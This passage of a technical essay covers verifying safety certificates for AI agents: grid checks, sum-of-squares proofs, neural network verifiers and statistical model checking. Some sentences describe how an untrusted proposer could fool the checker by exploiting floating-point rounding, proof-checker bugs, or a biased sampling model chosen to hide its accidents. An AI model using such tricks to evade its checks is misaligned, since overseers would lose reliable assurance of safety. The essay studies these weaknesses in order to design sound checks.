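
Even these figures are too low if the margin has to stay the same. Žikelić and colleagues measure distance by adding the differences in all coordinates. By this measure, the corner of a 0.01-wide cell is 0.01 from the centre in two dimensions but 0.03 in six. To keep the distance at 0.01 in six dimensions, the cells must be a third as wide. The check then covers about 4.7 × 10^16 cells and takes about 1,500 years.

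Each cell also takes more than one calculation, because the checker needs the expected value of *V* over all possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind. With a neural *V*, it generally can't compute this exactly, but it can divide the range of the noise into intervals, find an upper bound on *V* within each, multiply by the interval's probability, and add up the products. For example, suppose *V* after the next step is (1 + *w*/2)², where the noise *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The true expected value is about 1.083. Two intervals give an upper bound of 1.625, and twelve give 1.168. If the noise has two components, twelve intervals for each make 144 combinations, and the checker has to evaluate all of them for every cell.

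### Refining the grid

Most of the space may not need small cells. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, start with a coarse grid, then split and retest only the cells that fail. Before splitting a cell, their program tests whether the cell's centre violates the original condition, without the margin. If it does, splitting can't help, so the program returns the centre as a counterexample and training continues. Otherwise, it divides the cell according to how badly it failed.

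An untrusted proposer could do this refinement and send the final list of cells with *V*. The checker would only have to confirm that the cells cover the space and that each one passes. The list would remove the need for a search, as the hints in an LRAT file do. The check would take time proportional to the number of cells, which could still be enormous.

The margin also rules out some true claims. The check requires positive slack in every cell outside the target, so *V* has to keep falling. An agent that has no target and only has to stay safe forever can't have such a certificate. *V* can't fall forever, so it would be certain to reach 1/δ eventually, but Ville's inequality says the probability of this is at most δ. In the example with two errors, the slack is zero when both errors are zero, so a grid check fails near that point even though the algebraic proof works. The designer could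 make a small region around that point the target.

Another solution is to limit the claim to *N* steps and let *V* rise by up to a small amount *c* in each. The expected value of the frozen *V* is then at most 1 + *cN*, so the bound becomes δ(1 + *cN*). With δ = 0.001 and *c* = 0.0001, the probability of reaching a bad state within 10,000 steps is at most 0.002.

### What grid checks have certified

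*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) used neural networks as certificates that a system settles into a target region with probability 1. Žikelić and colleagues extended the idea to probabilities below 1 and tested it on three two-dimensional tasks with a time limit of three hours. They certified success with probability 93.3 per cent for a simple linear system, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum, and 90.4 per cent for a task in which an agent avoids two obstacles. A simple extension of the older certificates reached 83.4 and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

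Few people would accept a robot that may fail one time in ten. Higher probabilities of safety are harder to certify because *V* has to rise from 1 at the start to 1/δ in the bad states, so a smaller δ makes it steeper. In the simplest task that Badings and colleagues used, the nearest bad state is 1.15 from the starting region. If δ is one in a million, *V* needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 870,000, so the cells have to be tiny.

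Badings and colleagues solve this by training the network to represent the logarithm of *V*. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as 12. The margin also becomes relative, because if the logarithm changes by at most *Kr* within a cell, *V* changes by at most a factor of *e*^(*Kr*).

In the paper's example, δ = 0.0001 and *V* is about 148 at the point being checked. With the old margin, the expected value of *V* one step later would have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because *V* can't be negative. With the relative margin, it only has to be below 145.5. To do as well, the old method would need cells more than 60 times narrower, which means more than 3,600 times as many in two dimensions.

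The table shows the highest certified probability of success for each task. The number of cells in the starting grid is calculated from the size of the space and the initial cell size, and refinement adds more cells. The times are averages over the runs that finished.

| Task | Dimensions | Cells at the start | Probability certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 90,000 | 99.9999% | 42 s |
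| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 90,000 | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 20,000 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 40,000 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 420,000 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 420,000 | 99.99% | 400 s |
| Drone | 4 | 1.3 million | 99.99% | up to 90 min |

These times include training as well as checking. A typical task took 3 to 10 rounds of training and checking, and each check took about 20 seconds on a powerful graphics card. That is acceptable before an agent starts work but far too slow between two actions.

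The drone's four dimensions are the most in any of these grid experiments. Badings and colleagues call that result preliminary, and only five of the ten runs succeeded. The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the state space and the noise are bounded and that the checker has the exact dynamics, Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and noise distribution. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. A floating-point program has to round every bound in the safe direction, as Kohlen and colleagues' verified solver does, or its acceptance doesn't quite prove the claim.

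The training program could also change both the policy and *V*. Žikelić and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting from poorly trained policies. With the policies fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the policies could change, they certified bounds of 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still nothing for the pendulum. Some of the fixed policies may have been unsafe. Even so, a proposer that can adjust its plan to suit the checker has an advantage over one that must certify a fixed plan.

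An older method turns each cell into a state of an explicit model and then applies the methods for such models. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the approximation error accumulates with every step, so covering a longer period requires a larger model. A supermartingale certificate covers an unlimited future with one grid. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, adds that the best programs for building explicit models either produce small ones slowly or large ones quickly. He considers certificates a possible way to avoid this state explosion. If the checker needs a grid to verify the certificate, though, the amount of computation is again exponential.

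### Sums of squares

Checking a bound in high dimension does not always take exponential computation. The algebra in the example with two errors needed no grid, and it extends to many variables if the dynamics and *V* are polynomials. The expected value of *V* one step later is then also a polynomial in the state, and we can calculate its coefficients exactly from averages such as the mean of *w*². The checker has to confirm that the slack, a polynomial *p*, is never negative, and writing *p* as a sum of squares is enough to prove this.

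To do this, list all products of the variables up to half the degree of *p* in a vector **z**, and look for a symmetric matrix **Q** such that

*p* = **z**ᵀ**Qz**.

If **Q** is positive semidefinite, meaning that **v**ᵀ**Qv** is at least zero for every vector **v**, then *p* is a sum of squares. In the example with two errors, *p* is ¾*x*² − ½*xy* + ¼*y*². With **z** = (*x*, *y*), the rows of **Q** are (3/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4). The checker can test **Q** by completing the square, one variable at a time. This gives ¾(*x* − *y*/3)² + *y*²/6. Both coefficients are positive, so **Q** is positive semidefinite.

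For a polynomial of degree 4 in 10 variables, **z** has 66 entries: the number 1, the 10 variables, their 10 squares and the 45 products of two different variables. So **Q** is a 66 × 66 matrix. The checker multiplies out **z**ᵀ**Qz**, compares 1,001 coefficients with those of *p*, and tests **Q** with roughly 100,000 arithmetic operations. A grid with 200 cells along each of 10 dimensions would have about 10^23 cells, which would take over three billion years to test at a million cells per second.

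A complete certificate needs several such matrices, because *V* must also be non-negative everywhere and large in the bad states. If a condition only has to hold in part of the space, the certificate includes extra polynomials that describe that part, and these need matrices too. For a fixed degree, the size of each matrix grows only polynomially with the number of variables. With 100 variables and degree 4, a matrix has 5,151 rows.

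The degree matters more. If *V* has degree 4 and the dynamics are linear, the slack also has degree at most 4. With cubic dynamics the slack can have degree 12, and for 10 variables **Q** would then have 8,008 rows. Testing **Q** would take over 10^11 operations, which is feasible in floating point but slow with exact fractions.

The method can also fail to prove a true claim, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, as David Hilbert proved in 1888. This incompleteness is part of why the check can be fast, since deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial of degree 4 is ever negative is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding *V* and the matrices takes much more computation than checking them. Žikelić and colleagues mention this poor scaling and the restriction to polynomials as reasons for using neural networks instead.

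### Turning an approximate matrix into a proof

Proposers usually find **Q** with a semidefinite solver, a numerical program that searches for positive semidefinite matrices satisfying given linear equations. The solver works in floating point, so its answer is approximate. Multiplying out **z**ᵀ**Qz** may give coefficients that are wrong in the eighth decimal place, or **Q** may be slightly negative in some direction. A checker that ignores such errors could accept a false claim.

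Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing Sum of Squares Decompositions with Rational Coefficients*, describe a way to repair the matrix. The method rounds its entries to fractions, then adjusts them so that every coefficient of *p* is exactly right. Suppose *p* has one variable and **z** = (1, *x*, *x*²). The coefficient of *x*² is the sum of three entries of **Q**: the middle one and the top right and bottom left corners. If they add up to 1.0000001 and the coefficient should be 1, the method subtracts a third of the excess from each. Finally, it tests in exact arithmetic whether the new **Q** is positive semidefinite.

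The repair works if the solver's matrix is clearly positive in every direction and the adjustments are small by comparison. It may fail if *p* is zero somewhere, because **Q** then has a direction in which **v**ᵀ**Qv** is exactly zero, and even a tiny adjustment can make it negative. The proposer can sometimes avoid this by choosing a *V* with more slack or accepting a larger δ. In the example with two errors, *p* is zero when both errors are zero, but leaving the number 1 out of **z** removes the problem. In rare cases no exact repair exists. Scheiderer (2016), in *Sums of Squares of Polynomials with Rational Coefficients*, constructs polynomials with rational coefficients that are sums of squares only if the squares may contain irrational numbers.

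If the repair succeeds, the checker needs only exact arithmetic, and neither the solver nor its rounding is part of the trusted base. A theorem prover can also do the checking. *Verifying Nonlinear Real Formulas via Sums of Squares* (Harrison, 2007) connects a semidefinite solver to HOL Light, whose kernel verifies the resulting identity. If the repair fails, the checker rejects the certificate, and numerical error may then prevent the agent from taking a safe action.

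### Exact and approximate solvers

Another option is to use a solver to search for a state where the inequality fails. SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to formulas that include arithmetic, and some can handle polynomials exactly. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find polynomial certificates, as do Abate, Giacobbe and Roy. The proposer fixes the polynomial's degree, and the solver searches for coefficients that satisfy all the conditions.

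Both papers extend certificates to claims such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot keeps returning to its charger forever". Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on random walks, which have far simpler dynamics than most robots. An exact method for polynomials can take time exponential in the number of variables. According to Badings and colleagues, SMT solving also doesn't scale to large neural networks.

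Reinforcement learning may reduce the work of finding certificates. Many learning programs already estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards, a constant minus this function is a certificate for certain claims that hold with probability 1. The proof covers continuous spaces, but the experiments used only finite models and solved for the value function directly. A learned estimate would still have to pass a check at every point of the space, so the method doesn't reduce the work of checking certificates.

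If the dynamics include functions such as sine, it can be undecidable whether an inequality ever fails. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid this by requiring the variables to lie within known limits and allowing a one-sided error. Their "delta" is a numerical tolerance, unrelated to the δ in a reachability bound. The solver searches for a state where the inequality fails and returns one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means no such state exists, so the certificate is valid. "Delta-satisfiable" means only that the inequality would fail somewhere if it were changed by up to the tolerance. A checker that accepts only after the first answer is therefore sound, though it may reject a valid certificate if the inequality holds by too small a margin.

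Such a solver splits the space into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to discard boxes where the inequality can't fail. The method resembles refining a grid and can take exponential time in the number of variables. The interval arithmetic has to be correct. The solver's code also has to be correct, unless the solver records how it divided the space and a separate checker confirms every box. The solver must also be given a formula for the expected value of *V*, or a sound upper bound on it.

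Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, usually replaces probabilities with the worst case. It treats control as a game between an agent trying to stay safe and a disturbance of limited strength that pushes it toward a bad state. A program solves a differential equation backwards in time to find every state from which the disturbance can force the agent into a bad state. If the solution is exact, an agent that starts outside these states and follows the resulting policy stays safe for the whole period, however the disturbance behaves.

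The program must update every point of a grid at every time step, so the amount of computation again grows exponentially with dimension. In practice this limits direct calculations to about five dimensions. The result is also a numerical approximation that approaches the true answer as the grid becomes finer, but on any particular grid it may classify some dangerous states as safe. Without a separate bound on this error, the equation solver and its discretization belong to the trusted base. A proposer could still use the output to construct a candidate certificate, which would need its own check between the grid points.

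## Checking claims about neural networks

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a neural network's output can vary within a cell, but the limits that programs can compute quickly are often loose. For example, this small network has one input *x*, two hidden neurons *a* and *b*, and an output *y*:

- *a* = ReLU(*x*)
- *b* = ReLU(*x* − 1)
- *y* = *a* − 2*b*

The function ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. As *x* increases, *y* stays at 0 until *x* = 0, rises to 1 at *x* = 1, then falls, passing 0 again at *x* = 2. Since *y* never changes faster than *x*, the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. The quick method finds a limit for each layer and multiplies them. If *x* moves by *r*, the two hidden neurons move by a total of up to 2*r*, and if they move by a total of *s*, the output moves by up to 2*s*. The product is 4. A grid check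 using 4 instead of 1 would need cells a quarter as wide, and therefore 256 times as many in four dimensions. More layers can multiply the excess further.

Network verifiers analyze the individual neurons instead. They take a claim of the form "for every input in this region, the output stays within this set" and try either to prove it or to find an input that violates it. The network may be an agent's policy, its world model, its certificate, or a combination of these. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems, called cersyve, that combines a policy, the dynamics and a safety certificate in a single network. The verifier has to show that every state the certificate approves is safe and leads only to approved states. This claim involves no probabilities. Checking a supermartingale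 certificate *V* in the same way would require the combined network to contain a copy of *V* for each interval of the noise, or 144 copies in the earlier example with two noise components.

### Ruling out a violation

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network violates such a claim is NP-complete. A violation is easy to certify, because anyone can run the network on the input and look at the output. Finding one can be hard, because we can turn a SAT problem into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "*p* or *q* or not-*r*" becomes the neuron ReLU(*r* − *p* − *q*). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum of all such neurons is 0 exactly when every clause holds. To rule out fractional inputs, a second output adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for every input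 *x*, which is 0 if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

Proving that no input makes both outputs 0 therefore also proves that the clauses contradict one another, so it is as hard as refuting a list of clauses, even though the network has only one hidden layer. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that if every true claim about a ReLU network had a certificate of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP.

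As before, this is a worst-case statement. A claim about a single input is easy to check by computing the network's output at that input. Over a small region of inputs, most neurons may be decided, meaning that each one's input is either positive throughout the region or negative throughout it. A decided neuron is a linear function, so only the undecided neurons make the problem hard.

### Relaxing and splitting neurons

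Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output is at most 1.2 for every *x* between −2 and 2. The true maximum is 1, but we can't try every *x*. The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron. Here *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores that *a* and *b* depend on the same *x* and so includes cases where *a* is large while *b* is 0.

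A better method keeps *x* in the calculation and replaces each undecided neuron with a relaxation, a set of linear inequalities that the neuron always satisfies. For *a*, the inequalities are *a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *x* and *a* ≤ *x*/2 + 1. The upper limit is the straight line between the neuron's values at the ends of the range, 0 at *x* = −2 and 2 at *x* = 2. For *b*, we need only *b* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ *x* − 1. The largest *y* that these inequalities allow is 1.5, at *x* = 1, where the relaxation allows *a* = 1.5 but the real neuron gives 1. This bound is better than 2 but still above 1.2.

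The verifier then splits an undecided neuron into its two cases and bounds *y* separately in each. Splitting *a* is enough.

| Case | Inequalities to add up | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 0, so *a* = 0 | *b* ≥ 0, counted twice | *y* = −2*b* ≤ 0 |
| *x* ≥ 0, so *a* = *x* | *b* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ *x* − 1, counted once each | *y* = *x* − 2*b* ≤ 1 |

Both bounds are below 1.2, so the verifier has proved the claim without splitting *b*. If either bound had been too high, the verifier would have split *b* within that case and tried again. Once every neuron is decided, the inequalities describe the network exactly, so the process ends with either a proof or a violation. This method is called branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several verifiers, including Reluplex, are versions of it.

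The table is also a certificate. A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every *x* and that the inequalities in each row add up to the stated bound. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the checks for a bound. In the second row, the inequalities are *x* − *b* ≤ 1 and −*b* ≤ 0, each with weight 1. The checker tests that no weight is negative, that the weighted left-hand sides add up to *x* − 2*b*, and that the weighted right-hand sides add up to at most 1.2. Such weights are a Farkas certificate, like those for explicit models.

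For a larger network, the cases form a tree. Each split adds a branch, and each leaf holds a list of weights. The checker reads each part of the tree once, so checking time is linear in the certificate's size. But if every path through the tree has *k* splits, the tree has 2^*k* leaves.

### Proof trees in practice

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. They tested four claims per network, for a total of 180 problems, and Marabou found no violation in 113 of them.

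The proofs for these 113 had over 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. Splitting all 300 neurons in every case would give about 2 × 10^90 leaves per proof, so the relaxations and other shortcuts avoid nearly all of the splitting. If the check at each leaf takes about one multiplication per weight, an average proof takes about 170 million multiplications. A processor can do that in well under a second in floating point, but exact fractions would take much longer.

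Recording the proofs made Marabou 5.7 per cent slower on average, and checking them took 66.5 per cent less time than solving the problems. Checking is faster than searching by a much smaller factor here than in Carneiro's arithmetic library. A branch-and-bound proof is largely a record of the search, so a long search usually produces a long proof.

The check failed at 77 of the 1.46 million leaves, probably because of rounding in Marabou. These leaves affected 16 of the 113 proofs, since one failed leaf invalidates a proof. A slower SMT solver with sound arithmetic then confirmed each failed leaf in under 20 seconds. An agent's proposer could use the same method to repair a few leaves instead of losing a safe action. The SMT solver would become part of the trusted base unless it supplied its own proofs. Marabou's preprocessing was also in the trusted base, because it simplified each problem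 before proof recording began. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that proof production still worked with only some of the verifier's features.

Besides splits and weights, the trees contain lemmas. In the first case of the small example, *x* − 1 is at most −1, so a verifier could record the lemma *b* = 0. Each lemma needs its own weights to justify it, and verifiers record far more lemmas than they use. The proof above doesn't use *b* = 0, because *b* ≥ 0 is enough. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which lemmas each leaf depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and delete the rest. Depending on the benchmark, their best method cut average proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but made verification 7 to 20 per cent slower.

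These savings don't change the exponential worst case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that even small networks can have proofs that take up a lot of memory. Its alternative is to prove the claim for an abstraction, a simpler network that stands in for the original. The checker then needs proof that the simpler network allows everything the original can do, as with the abstractions of large models described earlier.

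### A verified checker

Marabou's own proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle make it accept a false proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a theorem prover whose programs can compute with exact numbers. They proved that valid weights at a leaf rule out a violation there, that the two cases of a split cover every possibility, and that each of Marabou's eight rules for lemmas is sound. They left the final theorem, that the whole program accepts only true claims, to future work.

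Exactness made checking much slower. On 90 problems from a small robot's navigation network, Marabou's checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average, while the Imandra checker took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. In this case the trusted check also took far longer than Marabou's untrusted search, which solved the problems and wrote the proofs in about 0.92 seconds.

Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make proofs about the program easier. This is plausible, since Chatterjee and colleagues' verified checker also uses exact fractions and still checks large explicit models quickly. A better implementation could probably recover much of the lost time, but nobody has measured how much. For now, a designer has to choose between a fast checker with rounding in its trusted base and a slow one without it.

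### What verifiers can settle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best measure of which claims verifiers can settle, with or without a certificate. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 claims about 467 networks, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes per claim. The table shows the four tools that settled the most claims.

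| Tool | Violations found | Claims proved | Total | Incorrect answers or missing violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the claims. Like most of the leading tools, it runs branch and bound on a graphics card, which can compute bounds for many cases at once. Its success rate doesn't predict how well it would do on an agent's claims, because the participants voted on the benchmarks and could tune their tools to them.

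The safety certificates in cersyve had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, while the largest image classifier, VGGNet16, had 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since a large network may have few undecided neurons in a small region. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function.

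A proposer can also do the opposite and train a network to be easy to verify, though this usually makes it perform somewhat worse. One competition benchmark includes networks that classify small photographs and should give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. The most accurate of these networks on the CIFAR-10 collection classified 85.37 per cent of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for only 60.28 per cent. On another 14.33 per cent, it timed out after 1,000 seconds. A narrower network was slightly less accurate, at 83.54 per cent, but α,β-CROWN proved its answers stable for 66.04 per cent of the images and timed out less than half as often. An agent that needs a proof before it acts might do better with the narrower network.

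None of these networks is a large language model. The benchmark closest to language, safeNLP, uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, then verifies a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. One of its two classifiers is meant to detect when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each such question, the creators generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The box may not match the intended set of sentences, and the proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase that the language model places outside it.

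### Wrong answers without proofs

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, including cases where a tool reported a violation but did not supply a valid one. Agate had 955 such incorrect answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out violations. After an extensive search, SobolBox sometimes reports that no violation exists, although its developer acknowledges that such answers are not sound.

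These counts probably miss some errors. When two tools give different results, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it. If every tool misses the same violation, nobody notices unless the organizers already know the right answer. For this reason, the benchmark SoundnessBench contains violations that standard searches have trouble finding, and another benchmark uses networks built from SAT problems with known answers.

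The competition doesn't yet require proofs that no violation exists, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. So accepting most of the claims that the tools verified means trusting the whole verifier, its numerical libraries and the graphics card. This is a greater concern with Vibecheck, which came second, because its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck had no incorrect answers in the competition, but a user who wants more assurance than that has to read the code.

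### Real numbers and deployed networks

One problem with rounding is that a verifier can make rounding errors in its own calculations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports violations of claims that two verifiers had accepted. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues showed that someone can design a network to make a supposedly reliable verifier wrongly accept it. Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic solves this problem.

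The second problem is that even a perfect proof is about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of the operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 gives 10^16, so (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 is 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 is 1. Two computers running the same network with the same weights can add the terms in different orders, and some graphics cards may change the order from one run to the next.

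Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that, because of this gap, no leading verifier they know of guarantees the safety of deployed networks. They built networks that behave differently depending on features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding what a deployed network computes takes much more computation than bounding the real-number version.

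A network trained without any intention to deceive is unlikely to depend on rounding in this way, although outputs very close to a limit may still cross it. But an untrusted proposer that supplies its own policy network could look for this weakness, just as someone could write a false proof that exploits a bug in a proof checker's kernel.

The 2026 competition faced a milder form of the problem. Earlier competitions let a reported violation miss the stated limits slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another got credit for finding a violation of it. The organizers now run each reported input through one fixed version of a standard program. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output misses the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues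 acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle which borderline violations are real.

The designer of an agent has more control than the organizers of a competition, and can fix the hardware, the software and the order of operations, then verify the network for that arithmetic. Alternatively, the designer can require a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. In single precision, for example, adding 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100 gives an error of at most about 0.006, in any order. Calculating such a margin for every neuron takes little time, and a network with enormous weights that cancel out would get a very large margin and fail the check. But margins accumulate from layer to layer, so a deep network might fail even if it is safe.

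### Explanations as certificates

Branch and bound does not use any understanding of how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) investigates whether such understanding can shorten proofs. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. The paper studies small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to output the largest of *K* numbers, a task called Max-of-K. The claim to prove is that a network's accuracy on this task is at least some stated level.

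The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with four input numbers and 64 possible values for each, it takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million. If the network is found to work by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can check separately that attention favours the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs and that copying works for each number. The resulting bound on accuracy is looser, because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything this explanation leaves out.

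*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The explanation serves as a certificate. It can come from an untrusted source if the program is sound for any explanation, because a wrong explanation can then only loosen the bound. Gross and colleagues also treat the tightness of the bound as a measure of how faithful the explanation is.

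"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports preliminary evidence that more understanding of a network leads to shorter proofs. But the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about how the network turns the number it attends to into an output. They identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which changes the output by at most 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are effectively random, they typically add up to about 0.1 or less. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for a total of 1. In a network with several layers, the allowance for each layer carries into the next, and the bound can become useless even though the explanation is essentially right.

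These transformers had a single layer and lacked components that practical language models use. Gross and colleagues left larger models to future work, and a follow-up by Wu and colleagues later in 2024 also used small networks, with one hidden layer. A lower bound on accuracy limits how often the network is wrong on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, so it could limit the probability of a harmful output only if the agent's real inputs came from that distribution. Gross and colleagues suggest handling the structureless errors by estimating the typical case heuristically instead of allowing for the worst case, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

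## Checks that accept a small chance of error

A checker that accepts a small chance of error can often do far less work. Statistical model checking, the simplest such method, simulates the model many times with random numbers and counts how often the policy ends up in a bad state. It requires a fixed policy and a program that simulates the model, but not a list of the states. Forty of the factories described earlier have about a trillion combinations of strikes, but simulating one day takes only forty random draws. Extra dimensions make each run a little slower but don't increase the number of runs, whereas a grid check in six dimensions could take 1,500 years.

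### How many runs

Suppose the checker simulates *N* independent runs and uses the fraction that end badly as its estimate of the probability of harm. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the estimate is wrong by ε or more with probability at most 2*e*^(−2*N*ε²). To keep this chance of error at or below α, it is enough to have

*N* ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 99 per cent confidence, ε and α are both 0.01, and *N* is about 26,500. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is more runs than necessary. At 95 per cent confidence and the same error, Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures, requires at most 9,701.

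Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so a claim that is only just true takes many runs to check. For example, the cautious robot vacuum cleaner falls with probability 1/101, and the claim is that this probability is at most 1/100. A check based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 235 million runs to tell these probabilities apart at 99 per cent confidence, and it would still reject the true claim about half the time. With the two-fraction certificate, two lines of arithmetic settle the same claim.

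When the permitted risk is tiny, the checker can simply insist on seeing no failures. If the true risk is above *p*, the probability of *N* clean runs is less than (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is at most *e*^(−*pN*). So the checker needs

*N* = ln(1/α) / *p*

clean runs. To support a risk below one in a million at 99 per cent confidence, it needs about 4.6 million. *SMC-ES* (2026) applies a guarantee of this form to control policies: the check either returns a counterexample or supports the claim that the probability of failure is below a chosen limit. At one second per run, 4.6 million runs take 53 days on one processor, or 77 minutes on a thousand.

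This rule also rejects many safe policies. A policy with half the permitted risk passes only 10 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a policy's risk has to be about one-ninetieth of the limit.

Many tools use statistics that don't support their stated confidence. The textbook confidence interval extends a multiple of the estimated standard deviation on either side of the estimate. If 100 runs all end well, the estimate and its standard deviation are both 0, so the method gives a risk of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that only 2 of 10 tools used a method that is proved sound when the user specifies the precision and the tool chooses the number of runs. Averages are even harder to estimate reliably than probabilities. On a model whose average depends on a rare but very large value, intervals meant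 to be right 95 per cent of the time were right about 39 per cent of the time. A sound method for averages generally needs a known limit on how large a single result can be. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) extends sound sampling to quantiles and to CVaR, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes.

### Rare accidents, endless runs and free choices

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose an accident happens only if six independent parts all fail, each with probability 1/10, so its probability is one in a million. The checker simulates a biased model in which each part fails with probability 1/2, so on average one run in 64 ends in an accident. To correct for the bias, each accident counts as (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064 instead of 1, which keeps the expected average at one in a million. Because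 no run can count for more than 0.000064, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 9,400 runs are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the estimate is too low by at most one in a million. The same inequality gives 2.3 trillion runs for ordinary sampling.

The saving depends on the choice of biased model. Suppose the original model also has a seventh part that can cause the accident by itself, with probability one in 100,000, and the biased model leaves that probability unchanged. The true risk is now about 11 in a million, but 9,400 runs have only a 9 per cent chance of including a failure of the seventh part, so the estimate will usually be about one in a million. The limit on the weights also no longer holds, since an accident caused by the seventh part can have a weight as high as (0.9/0.5)^6, or about 34. Unless someone proves that no accident has a large weight, that claim is part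 of the trusted base. An untrusted proposer that chose the biased model could use it to hide its accidents. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) constructs the biased model from an abstraction of the original one, in a way that gives a valid confidence interval for the original.

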